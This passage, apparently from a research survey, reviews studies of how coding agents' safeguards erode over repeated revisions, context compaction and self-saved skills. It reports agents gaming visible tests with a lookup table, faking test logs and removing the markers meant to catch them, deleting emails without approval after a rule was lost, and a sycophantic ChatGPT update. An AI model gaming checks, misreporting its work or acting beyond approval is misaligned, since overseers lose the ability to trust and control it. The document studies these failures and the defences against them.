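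*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with longer chains of revisions. Models repeatedly edited initially correct programs that decide whether an agent may take an action, to make them more efficient or easier to read. Three open models (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) worked for 12 rounds, with only limited testing in the first few. For programs that handle user consent, only 33.3 percent of the final versions were safe when the models edited the latest version each round, compared with 90.3 percent when they edited the original each round. But failures were rare in programs that controlled login sessions and file access.

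Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with full testing in every round. After four rounds, all 24 of its programs had passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that made permission potentially dependent on approval held elsewhere, and 22 of the 24 programs took unauthorised actions. The original programs remained safe because they checked the current permission on every request, whereas an optimised program might store an earlier decision and reuse it. The revisions had broken no existing rule, but they had removed a protection against rule changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs mostly blocked allowed actions instead, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct.

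Short conversations can damage a program's correctness more than its security. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang et al., 2025) compared programs written from a single request with programs built over three requests. When Claude Opus 4 added functions step by step, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 51.9 to 30.8 percent, while the share that worked but were insecure rose only from 12.7 to 14.7 percent. The share of working but insecure programs fell slightly when the later requests only reorganised the code.

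Reorganising code still carries some risk with more recent models. *REFINE* (2026) examined code that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.8 had reorganised. Between 82 and 90 percent of the results passed a combined check for whether features such as public methods, conditions and error handling were still there. A missing method may be harmless, so the 10 to 18 percent that failed are not all security losses.

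The newest models can also copy a flaw that is already in a project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked five agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The researchers kept the task the same but varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure or insecure. Insecure examples reduced the share of secure solutions by 35.4 percentage points on average, and by at least 25 points for every agent. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9 percent of the time.

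Each test covered only one step, on 20 pairs of tasks. But if agents copy flaws in this way, each lost safeguard makes the next loss more likely. Security could then deteriorate faster over a long chain of revisions than the first few rounds suggest, unless the agent also reviews and repairs the code it has already written.

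## Experiments on long chains of changes by coding agents

The security experiments ran for at most 12 rounds. Studies of ordinary software features have used longer chains. They don't test safeguards, but they measure whether a behaviour established by one request still works after later edits, which matters for safety. Their hidden tests stand in for safety invariants, and each regression means the program has lost a property, whether a correct date format or a permission check.

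Broken features are an imperfect substitute for lost safeguards, because users soon notice a broken feature, while a missing permission check may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. As with the document-editing tests, agents might also take more care with explicit safety rules. The results are therefore better evidence of how losses happen than of how often safeguards would fail.

### Twenty requests on one project

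In the main experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents the chains in BOBA-Bench. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to commits in which developers changed code and tests together. Claude models wrote the instructions from the developers' new tests, and models from three families checked that the instructions covered what the tests required. The agents never saw those tests. They started a fresh conversation for each request and received no feedback on earlier ones.

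Completion rates averaged 51 percent, ranging from 39 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Between 23 and 43 percent of attempts, depending on the model, broke a test that had been passing.

Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51 percent with a 95 percent success rate on requests taken one at a time. But by the survival formula, a 95 percent success rate per request leaves only 36 percent of 20-request chains without a failure, close to the observed 39 percent. The totals alone therefore don't show that one mistake leads to another.

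In about 44 percent of first failures, the agent broke earlier behaviour. In 85 percent of those cases, an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed that behaviour, typically three requests back. In 38.5 percent of all first failures, the new feature passed all its tests and only older behaviour broke, so a reviewer who tested only the latest request would have accepted the work.

Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point, only 27 percent passed again later in the chain, usually within one or two requests. In the two-state model, this is a low repair rate.

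Sometimes an agent's own checking caused the loss. In a project that converts data to text, Claude Fable 5 correctly implemented request two, which required a space and an opening brace after a name. While working on request four, which was about lists, the agent ran the project's visible tests and found two that still required a colon after the name. It added the colon and reported that all 87 tests passed, but hidden tests from requests two and three then failed. The visible tests were out of date because the benchmark hides the developers' updates to them. This mistake is less likely in a project where tests and code change together.

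### What an unnoticed mistake does to later work

Agents caused a new failure in 15.8 percent of requests on projects that already had one, compared with 6.6 percent on projects where all earlier tests had passed. This doesn't prove that the first failure caused the later ones, since agents fail more often at every stage of difficult projects. Code written by agents might also be harder to extend even when it works. Cuadron and Gupta ran separate experiments to distinguish these explanations.

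One experiment compared how well agents build on their own code and on the developers' code. An agent worked through the first part of a chain, retrying each request until the result passed the hidden tests. It then attempted the next request eight times on its own code and eight times on the developers' code. Across 11 models, the success rate averaged 1 percentage point lower on the agent's own code, and individual models ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Only three models did clearly worse on their own code.

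That is a small penalty, but the comparison leaves out the projects where agents did worst. For each model, it excludes 40 to 64 of the 140 projects because the agent never produced a verified starting point.

Another experiment varied whether the agent's earlier code was correct. After an agent submitted faulty work, it received the next request as if nothing were wrong. Cuadron and Gupta counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the old mistake did not count twice. The table gives the percentage of next requests that failed.

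| Model | After verified work | After an unnoticed mistake | Same requests on developers' code | After a repaired mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9 | 30.4 | not tested | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9 | 29.3 | not tested | 8.5 |

Comparing the first two columns of figures exaggerates the effect, because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. Comparing against the developers' code is fairer, because the requests are the same. By that comparison, an unnoticed mistake raised the failure rate by about 9 points for Claude Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, and only the Fable 5 result is compatible with no effect.

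It is less clear how the mistake causes later failures. The increase was still 14 to 26 points when the next request did not touch the code from the faulty one. It should have been smaller in those cases if the harm came only from building directly on broken functions, but the samples are small and the estimates imprecise. Forgetting does not seem to be the cause either. The agents kept one conversation throughout the chain, and when three of the models restarted in a new conversation with the same broken code, their failure rates changed by at most about 4 points.

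Failure rates after a repair were roughly as low as after work that passed the first time. This comparison may overstate how well repair works, because the mistakes that agents managed to fix were probably the simpler ones.

Each additional unnoticed mistake was associated with odds of failure 1.7 to 2.3 times as high, although the chains with many mistakes were also the difficult ones. The nearly constant failure rate described earlier therefore applies only to a chain's first mistake. Using it for the rest of the chain would make a safety estimate too optimistic.

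### How well agents check finished work

Agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97 percent of their submissions, but a passing run barely predicted whether a submission would pass the request's hidden tests. After a passing run, 8.3 percent of submissions failed them, compared with 8.6 percent of all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that the agents tested what they had written rather than what they had been asked to write.

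*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in 12 models. In 75.3 percent of failed runs, the agent had either not tested the relevant path through the software or tested a stand-in for it. One agent's test of an internal merge routine passed while the live service still used the old behaviour. In the login example, this is like testing the username check without confirming that the login page calls it.

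Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent could catch what the first one missed. They had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The reviewers could write and run tests, but when they reached a verdict, they were right 53 percent of the time. Seven of the models accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, caught more mistakes but rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct implementations. The best reviewer's *J*, which would be 1 for a perfect verifier, was 0.15.

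The three GPT models were also much more lenient with their own work. They accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations but only 37 to 52 percent of those by other models. A developer who has one of these models review its own changes therefore gets a much less strict review.

The sample was unusually hard because an agent had already submitted every wrong implementation as finished, so few of the mistakes would have been obvious. Some of the hidden tests may also have been unfair. When a model reran disputed cases, it attributed about 17 percent of all recorded failures to tests that were stricter than the instructions or conflicted with them. A reviewer that accepts code that failed such a test is not clearly mistaken. The 53 percent therefore probably understates how well these models review code in general. The result is still discouraging, because a reviewer in a real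 loop also sees mainly the mistakes that the author missed.

Outside information helped more. In a further experiment, whenever an agent's work failed hidden tests, the agent was told that the work had failed, but not why, and had one chance to repair it. Average completion rose from 51 to 59 percent, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models.

The same repairs also broke working code. The share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. This is a good trade for ordinary features, because more projects end in working order, but it could be a bad one for a rule that must hold in every round, such as "delete nothing without approval".

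More specific feedback was more efficient. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the bare message led to a repair in about 30 percent of cases, and naming the failing tests raised this to about 46 percent. Repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds raised the repair rate to 54 and 59 percent, but the later rounds added little.

When GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were told that correct work had failed, they broke it in less than 2 percent of cases, compared with 8 to 15 percent in the study of false criticism described earlier. The rate may be lower because a bare rejection gives the agent nothing specific to change. But the damage adds up over a chain of changes, and when half of all correct submissions were wrongly rejected, most of the benefit of verification disappeared.

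### Regressions despite regular feedback

Agents can break earlier work even when they see which tests are failing in every round. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 stretches of real project history, which covered an average of 233 days and 71 commits. In each round, an "architect" agent examined the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent implemented them. The pair had up to 20 rounds to try to reach the point the developers had reached.

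Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without any regression, and only two Claude Opus models did so on more than half. These rates are much worse than those in BOBA-Bench, but the models were older and the tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback makes regressions more common.

Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent but smaller over time for most models. They became more frequent in 12 of the 20 models and smaller in 11, but these majorities are too narrow to establish a trend in either direction. If each model were equally likely to go either way, 12 or more would show an increase in frequency about a quarter of the time.

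Feng and colleagues' agents kept the whole conversation from one request to the next and received reports of failures. Even so, 11.4 percent of the requirements the agents had met failed at a later check, so forgetting earlier requests can be only part of the explanation.

Even with failure reports, the agents made only 15.4 percent of the failed stages completely correct within two corrections. Of the individual repairs that succeeded, 20.9 percent left the software with another requirement unmet. A repair loop that stops when the reported symptom disappears would miss those unmet requirements.

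### Higher test scores without better software

Visible tests do not fully solve the problem of missing verification, because when agents repeatedly revise their code to pass them, the pass rate becomes a proxy score that can rise without the software improving. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

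The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined them. In the database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. The instructions required the software to support such combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The worst gaps between visible and hidden results grew with task size, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. The relationship was loose because some short tasks were difficult and some long ones divided neatly into parts.

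Further revision never eliminated the gap during the search, and for Codex and Claude Code the typical gap grew in later steps. The largest gaps often grew as well. The typical gap was steadier with one search method, which continued a single line of revisions and kept the version with the best visible score, but it did not disappear there either.

In one run, Codex had to write a compiler for the C programming language. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. A later version used the computer's existing compiler to work out the expected output for every visible test, then stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher. Selecting versions this way could also discard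 a safeguard.

Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but failed in combination. In the database task, for example, the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but failures like this are better described as poor engineering that the visible tests did not detect.

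Adding more realistic visible tests had mixed results. Tests that combined features reduced the database gap from 35 to 9 points, but the compiler gap increased by 25 points, and the gap changed little on several tasks. Better tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but lacks a signal to do it.

### Whether agent-written code itself decays

Cuadron and Gupta blame unnoticed mistakes, but agents' code might also become harder to work with while still passing its tests. The main evidence that the code's structure deteriorates comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 agents 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. The agents started with no code and repeatedly extended their own programs. The instructions described only what the program should do, so the agents had to choose its internal design.

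One measure, structural erosion, indicates how far a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. Each function has a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with two paths and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 100 together, so erosion is 67 percent. The agents' average was 68 percent, compared with 34 percent for 473 projects by human developers.

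Erosion increased in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of the human projects. The share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5 percent of runs. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options. The comparison with people is only rough, because the agents were building small programs from scratch, and one stage can change a large part of a small program.

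Instructions to avoid redundant or overcomplicated code made the initial code better and lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49 to 21 percent. But except with GPT-5.4, the code usually deteriorated at about the same rate as without them. *SWE-CI* also found evidence of structural problems. Even on tasks that the agents solved, all 20 models scored worse than the developers on a maintainability index, although most models followed surface conventions such as naming rules more closely.

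These results do not show that the worse structure caused later failures. Agents in *SlopCodeBench* passed fewer tests in later stages, but they also had more requirements to meet by then, and no agent started those stages from clean code. When the new instructions more than halved GPT-5.5's erosion, the share of stages in which it passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. If erosion were the main cause of failure, that share should have risen, unless the instructions hurt performance in some other way.

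In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects and tested five coding systems with two models. Each system attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with its own, which produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

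Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own earlier changes. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When the earlier tests also had to pass, success fell from 33.6 to 19.6 percent, a gap of 14.0 points. Part of this larger gap is automatic, because a failure from an earlier task counts against the agent again.

The deficit was concentrated in projects that were already broken. When agents built on their own changes, 68 percent of attempts started from code that failed earlier tests, and only 1.9 percent of those attempts ended with all tests passing. Where the earlier tests passed and the next task was not already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

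Pan and colleagues say that this rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point, but that holds only for the measure that combines old and new tests. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, and the interval includes disadvantages of up to 3.8 points. The sequences were also short, with no task following more than two earlier changes. The developers' versions of those changes had a median length of 17 lines.

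BOBA-Bench extends the comparison by testing verified code after 4, 9 and 14 requests for five models. Cuadron and Gupta found that the disadvantage of agent-written code did not grow consistently. The two experiments suggest that, over chains of this length, unnoticed mistakes explain most of the failures better than deteriorating code structure does. The structure does seem to deteriorate, but so far this has had little measurable effect on the next request.

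Slower decay is still possible. Among BOBA-Bench chains that had not yet failed, the failure rate per request, averaged across the ten models, rose from 3.7 percent in the first five requests to 5.3 percent in the last five. This could be because the code became more awkward, or because each new request had more earlier behaviour that it might break.

The result is also less reassuring for safeguards than for features, because "verified" means only that the code passes the existing tests. The optimised permission programs in the previous section passed their tests, and so did the login function after it lost its username check. Tangled code may matter more when tests miss the loss of a safeguard, because someone then has to notice the missing check by reading a 240-line function.

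## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own context, memory and rules

Agents also rewrite text such as summaries of long sessions and the notes, skills and rules they save for later tasks. People can find a missing check by reading a program, but they rarely read this text. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that rewriting it can remove a prohibition or introduce an unsafe habit without any change to the model's weights.

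### How compaction loses a rule

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how most coding agents compact their history:

1. The harness keeps track of how many tokens the conversation contains and compares the count with a threshold, typically 90 to 95 percent of what the model can hold.
2. At the threshold, it asks the model to summarise the work so far.
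3. It discards the conversation and starts a new one with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When the new conversation fills up, the model summarises again. It now works from the first summary, because the original messages are gone.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project and adds, "Don't touch the billing folder." The summary omits this rule and the name of the file the agent was editing. The agent can find the file again by looking at recent changes, but nothing in the billing folder shows that the user has forbidden changes to it, so in the two-state model the repair rate for the lost rule is close to zero.

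The rule is also more likely to be missing from the summary. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without knowing about a prohibition, although it may then violate it.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after a summary has replaced the message that stated it. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a user request that the rule forbade. Seven models each ran nine such scenarios three times, and a program checked whether the agent's final action had the forbidden effect.

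No model broke a rule that was still in the conversation. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30 percent of runs on average. The rate was 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. When no rule had been stated, the average was 47 percent, so compaction removed almost two-thirds of the rules' effect.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate was even higher after compaction (59 percent, or 16 of 27 runs) than without any rule (37 percent, or 10 of 27). Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but a difference of six runs could easily be chance.

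There is better evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, it took the forbidden action in 60 percent of runs. When the same summary included the rule, it never did. GLM-5.1 therefore did well in the main experiment because its own summaries kept the rule.

Chen also had three models continue from one another's summaries. When GLM-5.1 had written the summary, each model broke rules in at most 13 percent of runs. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written it, the rates were 93 percent for DeepSeek itself, 53 percent for GLM-5.1 and 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen attributes the failure to the summariser and not the agent, but the range from 33 to 93 percent suggests that both matter. Each rate comes from only 15 runs.

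Five of the nine rules were company policies that a model could not guess, such as a $100 spending limit, and compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four were norms that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. "Delete nothing without approval" is closer to the first group, since deleting old files is often helpful.

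These tests deliberately used severe compaction. When Chen reduced the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78 percent after four rounds.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an approval rule in an experiment modelled on a reported inbox deletion from February 2026. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was asked to review 460 emails and suggest which to delete. The user added, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted user then told the agent to carry on, without approving any deletion. The researchers collected 20 summaries and continued from each one five times.

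The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails in 30 of 100 continuations, five from each of 20 summaries. Only 5 of the summaries still contained the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations without the rule and in 2 of the 25 with it. The evidence is weaker than these totals suggest, because continuations from the same summary are not independent.

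Even when the scripted user repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one case, the agent itself wrote text resembling the user's approval. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

### How often summaries drop rules

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different rules into long conversations and checked whether they survived compaction. On average, only 17 percent did. Open models and simpler methods, such as keeping only the last five turns, preserved about 6 percent of the rules on average, while GPT-5.4 mini preserved about 50 percent. GPT-5.4 mini's results ranged from 7 to 98 percent depending on the summary prompt and the type of conversation.

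The summaries of 100,000-token conversations were only a few hundred tokens long. On conversations of 10,000 tokens, the best retention was about 90 percent. One summariser kept 80 percent of rules stated at the end of a conversation, 57 percent of those in the middle and 36 percent of those at the beginning, where people often state standing rules.

Some of these tests were probably too hard. Each chat conversation combined an average of 128 separate exchanges, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first as no longer applying. But even when the rules occurred naturally in software issues, no method kept more than 28.6 percent of them.

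Losing those natural rules had a smaller effect on behaviour. In a multiple-choice test after compaction, the model chose the compliant action 80 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 98 percent when the researchers restated the rule. Many of the rules presumably required what the model would have done anyway.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81 percent of 269 user instructions. Summaries dropped 6.2 percent of instructions about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. With a second judge model, measured losses were somewhat higher overall, but the broad pattern was the same.

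### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the loss

Salle and colleagues ran four models on three long benchmarks, in which agents replicate research papers, rebuild a program without its source code, or train a small language model. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest.

With frequent compaction, scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on replicating papers but did not fall on rebuilding programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely to show much of an effect.

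The program-rebuilding task included three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth dropped an average of 1.93, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

Salle and colleagues interpret the increase as a loss that compounds from one summary to the next. Some of it may instead reflect differences between models, because models that compacted more often produced more of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often at the lowest threshold, and it dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

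An ordinary benchmark is unlikely to reveal such losses. Its goal stays the same throughout, nobody adds instructions along the way, and the agent's progress is saved in files, which the agent can read after compaction to recover most of what it needs. The score measures the finished product, which may be just as good even if the agent forgot a rule about how to make it.

Salle and colleagues changed the score of every run that broke a rule to zero, to see what the ordinary scores left out. Runs with at least 32 compactions then scored 0.28 below the average for their task, although their ordinary scores had been within 0.07 of it. The drop may not be due to compaction, because longer runs also give an agent more time to cheat.

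A closer test, which checked each rule between one compaction and the next, found no clear link between losing a rule and breaking it. Agents broke a dropped rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent) and a retained one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 percent), a difference that could be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it had done so before the first compaction.

These rates are far below those in *Governance Decay*, probably because every session in that paper ended with a request for the forbidden action. An agent rebuilding a program may go through many compactions without any reason to use the internet. Losing a prohibition is therefore most dangerous when a later request makes the forbidden action the obvious next step, as "carry on" did in the inbox experiment.

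### Keeping rules outside the summary

The most successful remedies preserve rules without relying on the summariser. With pinning, the harness stores each rule separately and reinserts its exact wording after every compaction. Wang and colleagues tested a similar method in which a small second model reads each user message, adds any lasting instruction to a list, and attaches the list to the summary.

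| Remedy | What the test measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary prompt that asks for all lasting rules (Wang and colleagues) | Rules kept in chat conversations | 1–3% | 25–38% |
| Repeating the rule once after compaction (Wang and colleagues) | Inbox sessions with deletions | 30% | 13% |
| Separate list of rules (Wang and colleagues) | Rules kept in three types of conversation | 1–12% | 90–95% |
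| Pinned rules (Chen) | Runs that broke a rule | 30% | 0% |
| Rule in a system message that compaction leaves alone (Chen) | Runs that broke a company policy | 40% | 0% |

Pinning added about 47 tokens per compaction and did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90 percent when the rule was simply in the conversation.

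The harness still has to recognise a rule before pinning it. Chen limits the method to rules that can be quoted, which excludes any that a user only implies. In the other study, the second model missed 5 to 10 percent of rules, even though these were explicit. That study's procedure only adds rules, so a user would need some other way to withdraw one. An agent may also disobey a rule that is in its context, as the 13 inbox sessions show.

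### Lessons that turn into unsafe habits

When an agent saves lessons for later tasks, a new rule can do harm outside the situation that prompted it. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated personal assistant that had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna) worked through 48 sequences of tasks. In each sequence, the agent could rewrite one part of its harness, either its instruction files, its memory, or its tools and skills.

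In the first five tasks of every sequence, the agent received feedback on whether it had done the job, but none about safety. It could save lessons from this feedback. The researchers then froze the harness and gave the agent the remaining five tasks, which tested safety.

An agent might fail a safety test by chance, so Das and colleagues attributed a failure to self-revision only if a paired agent with no saved lessons completed the same task safely. A judge model also had to trace the failure to something the failing agent had saved, with a score of at least 4 out of 5.

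By this standard, self-revision caused failures in 316 of 720 tests (43.9 percent), while the paired agents had none. Task completion rose from 35.7 to 47.2 percent. Failures were most common when agents revised their tools and skills (55.8 percent), followed by instruction files (38.8 percent) and memory (37.1 percent). Kimi K2.5 failed most often, at 60.8 percent, and GPT-5.6 Luna least often, at 30.0 percent.

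These figures come from an automated search that rewrote each safety test up to five times, looking for a version that the revising agent failed and the paired agent passed. They are therefore not estimates of how often self-revising agents fail in ordinary use, and the zero for the paired agents is largely due to this selection. Across all 3,435 versions that the search tried, the revising agents failed 1,105 times (32 percent) and the paired agents 833 times (24 percent), a much smaller difference, though still too large to be chance.

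The full set of versions also shows that one pair of runs is weak evidence about a particular failure. The revising agent alone failed on 514 versions, but the paired agent alone failed on 242, so ordinary variation between runs could explain a good part of the 514. The judge's check should remove some of these cases, but Das and colleagues acknowledge that proving which saved lesson caused a failure would require comparing two agents that differ only in that lesson.

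One saved rule shows how a useful habit can spread beyond the tasks it came from. After tasks about family travel, Grok 4.3 wrote an instruction to treat identity, health and financial details as shareable whenever a request involved family coordination. Later, the user wanted to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and the agent wrote a note that named her doctor and described the medical appointment. The user had asked for "complete context" from the appointment, so the saved rule was not the only reason to disclose these details, but the paired agent kept them private.

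Das and colleagues also tried monitoring the agents' written reasoning. On Kimi K2.5, their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8 percent of the harmful outputs from agents with revised tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a tool.

Saved skills can also carry over harm from an earlier malicious request. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. In a later session, someone asks only for the project's standard scripts, and the agent follows the saved skill and leaks the files again.

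The experiment combined four agents, all running the model MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods for saving skills. Malicious tasks alternated with ordinary ones, and only the saved skills carried over between tasks. The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. In 19 of them, it retrieved an unsafe skill during three harmless tasks in a final session, and in 15 it then caused harm.

The average rate of harm in that session was 13.1 percent, but it fell to 1.5 percent when Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, so ordinary work rarely produced this kind of failure. This fits *SEABENCH*, where the researchers had to search for tasks on which a well-meant lesson went wrong.

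Mao and colleagues reduced the harm by having a model check each skill when the agent saved it and by tracking the results each time the agent reused it. On one agent, harm fell from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.3 to 40.7 percent. With a gentler version, harm was 5.3 percent and completion was 52.0 percent.

A version that judged skills only by usefulness, not safety, still reduced harm to 8.0 percent and raised completion to 72.0 percent. Each version had 150 final tasks, so the difference between 4.0 and 8.0 percent is only six tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discarding poor skills in general.

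### An agent that removed the markers used to check it

The risk changes when an agent can edit the checks on its own work. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own program but not its underlying model. The system tested each new version on programming tasks and archived every working version so that later ones could branch from it. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on a standard benchmark, up from 20 percent.

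The agent sometimes fabricated the results of its tools. Sakana AI, which took part in the project, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent once wrote a fake log of passing tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's working context, so it later treated its changes as tested.

The researchers then asked the system to fix this problem. They scored honest tool use by using special markers in the agent's output to detect fabricated results, and they told the agent not to remove the markers. Many of the resulting versions addressed the fabrication. But some removed the markers anyway, so the detector could not detect fabricated results, and one of these versions received a perfect score.

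This is a clear case of selection. The researchers noticed the removals because they could read every change to the program in the archive. The case shows that this failure is possible, but not how common it would be today, because Sakana AI does not say how often it happened and the main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

The agent could change the markers, but not the archive or the rule for choosing which version to modify next. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving future systems a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system.

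## What deployed systems and successive releases show

In deployed systems, people still make most of the revisions. Models help write, test and review changes, but developers usually choose which changes to make and when to release them. Public accounts of failures therefore show how safeguards fail in practice, but not how often a revision loop fails when a model controls it.

### A ChatGPT update that became sycophantic

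On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety concern, partly because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

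OpenAI makes such updates by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them in one model. This update changed how user feedback, memory and newer data were used. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so the contribution of each is uncertain.

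The combined model went through four kinds of check before release:

- automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and general usefulness
- hands-on testing by experienced staff
- safety tests, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive results and released the update.

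None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward signal. If users rate agreeable answers highly, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and an A/B test that uses those ratings then counts the change as an improvement. An acceptance gate offers little protection against over-optimisation when it uses the same proxy score as training.

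By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since begun adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative. The second change is probably more useful, because sycophancy tests cannot detect other problems that nobody thought to measure.

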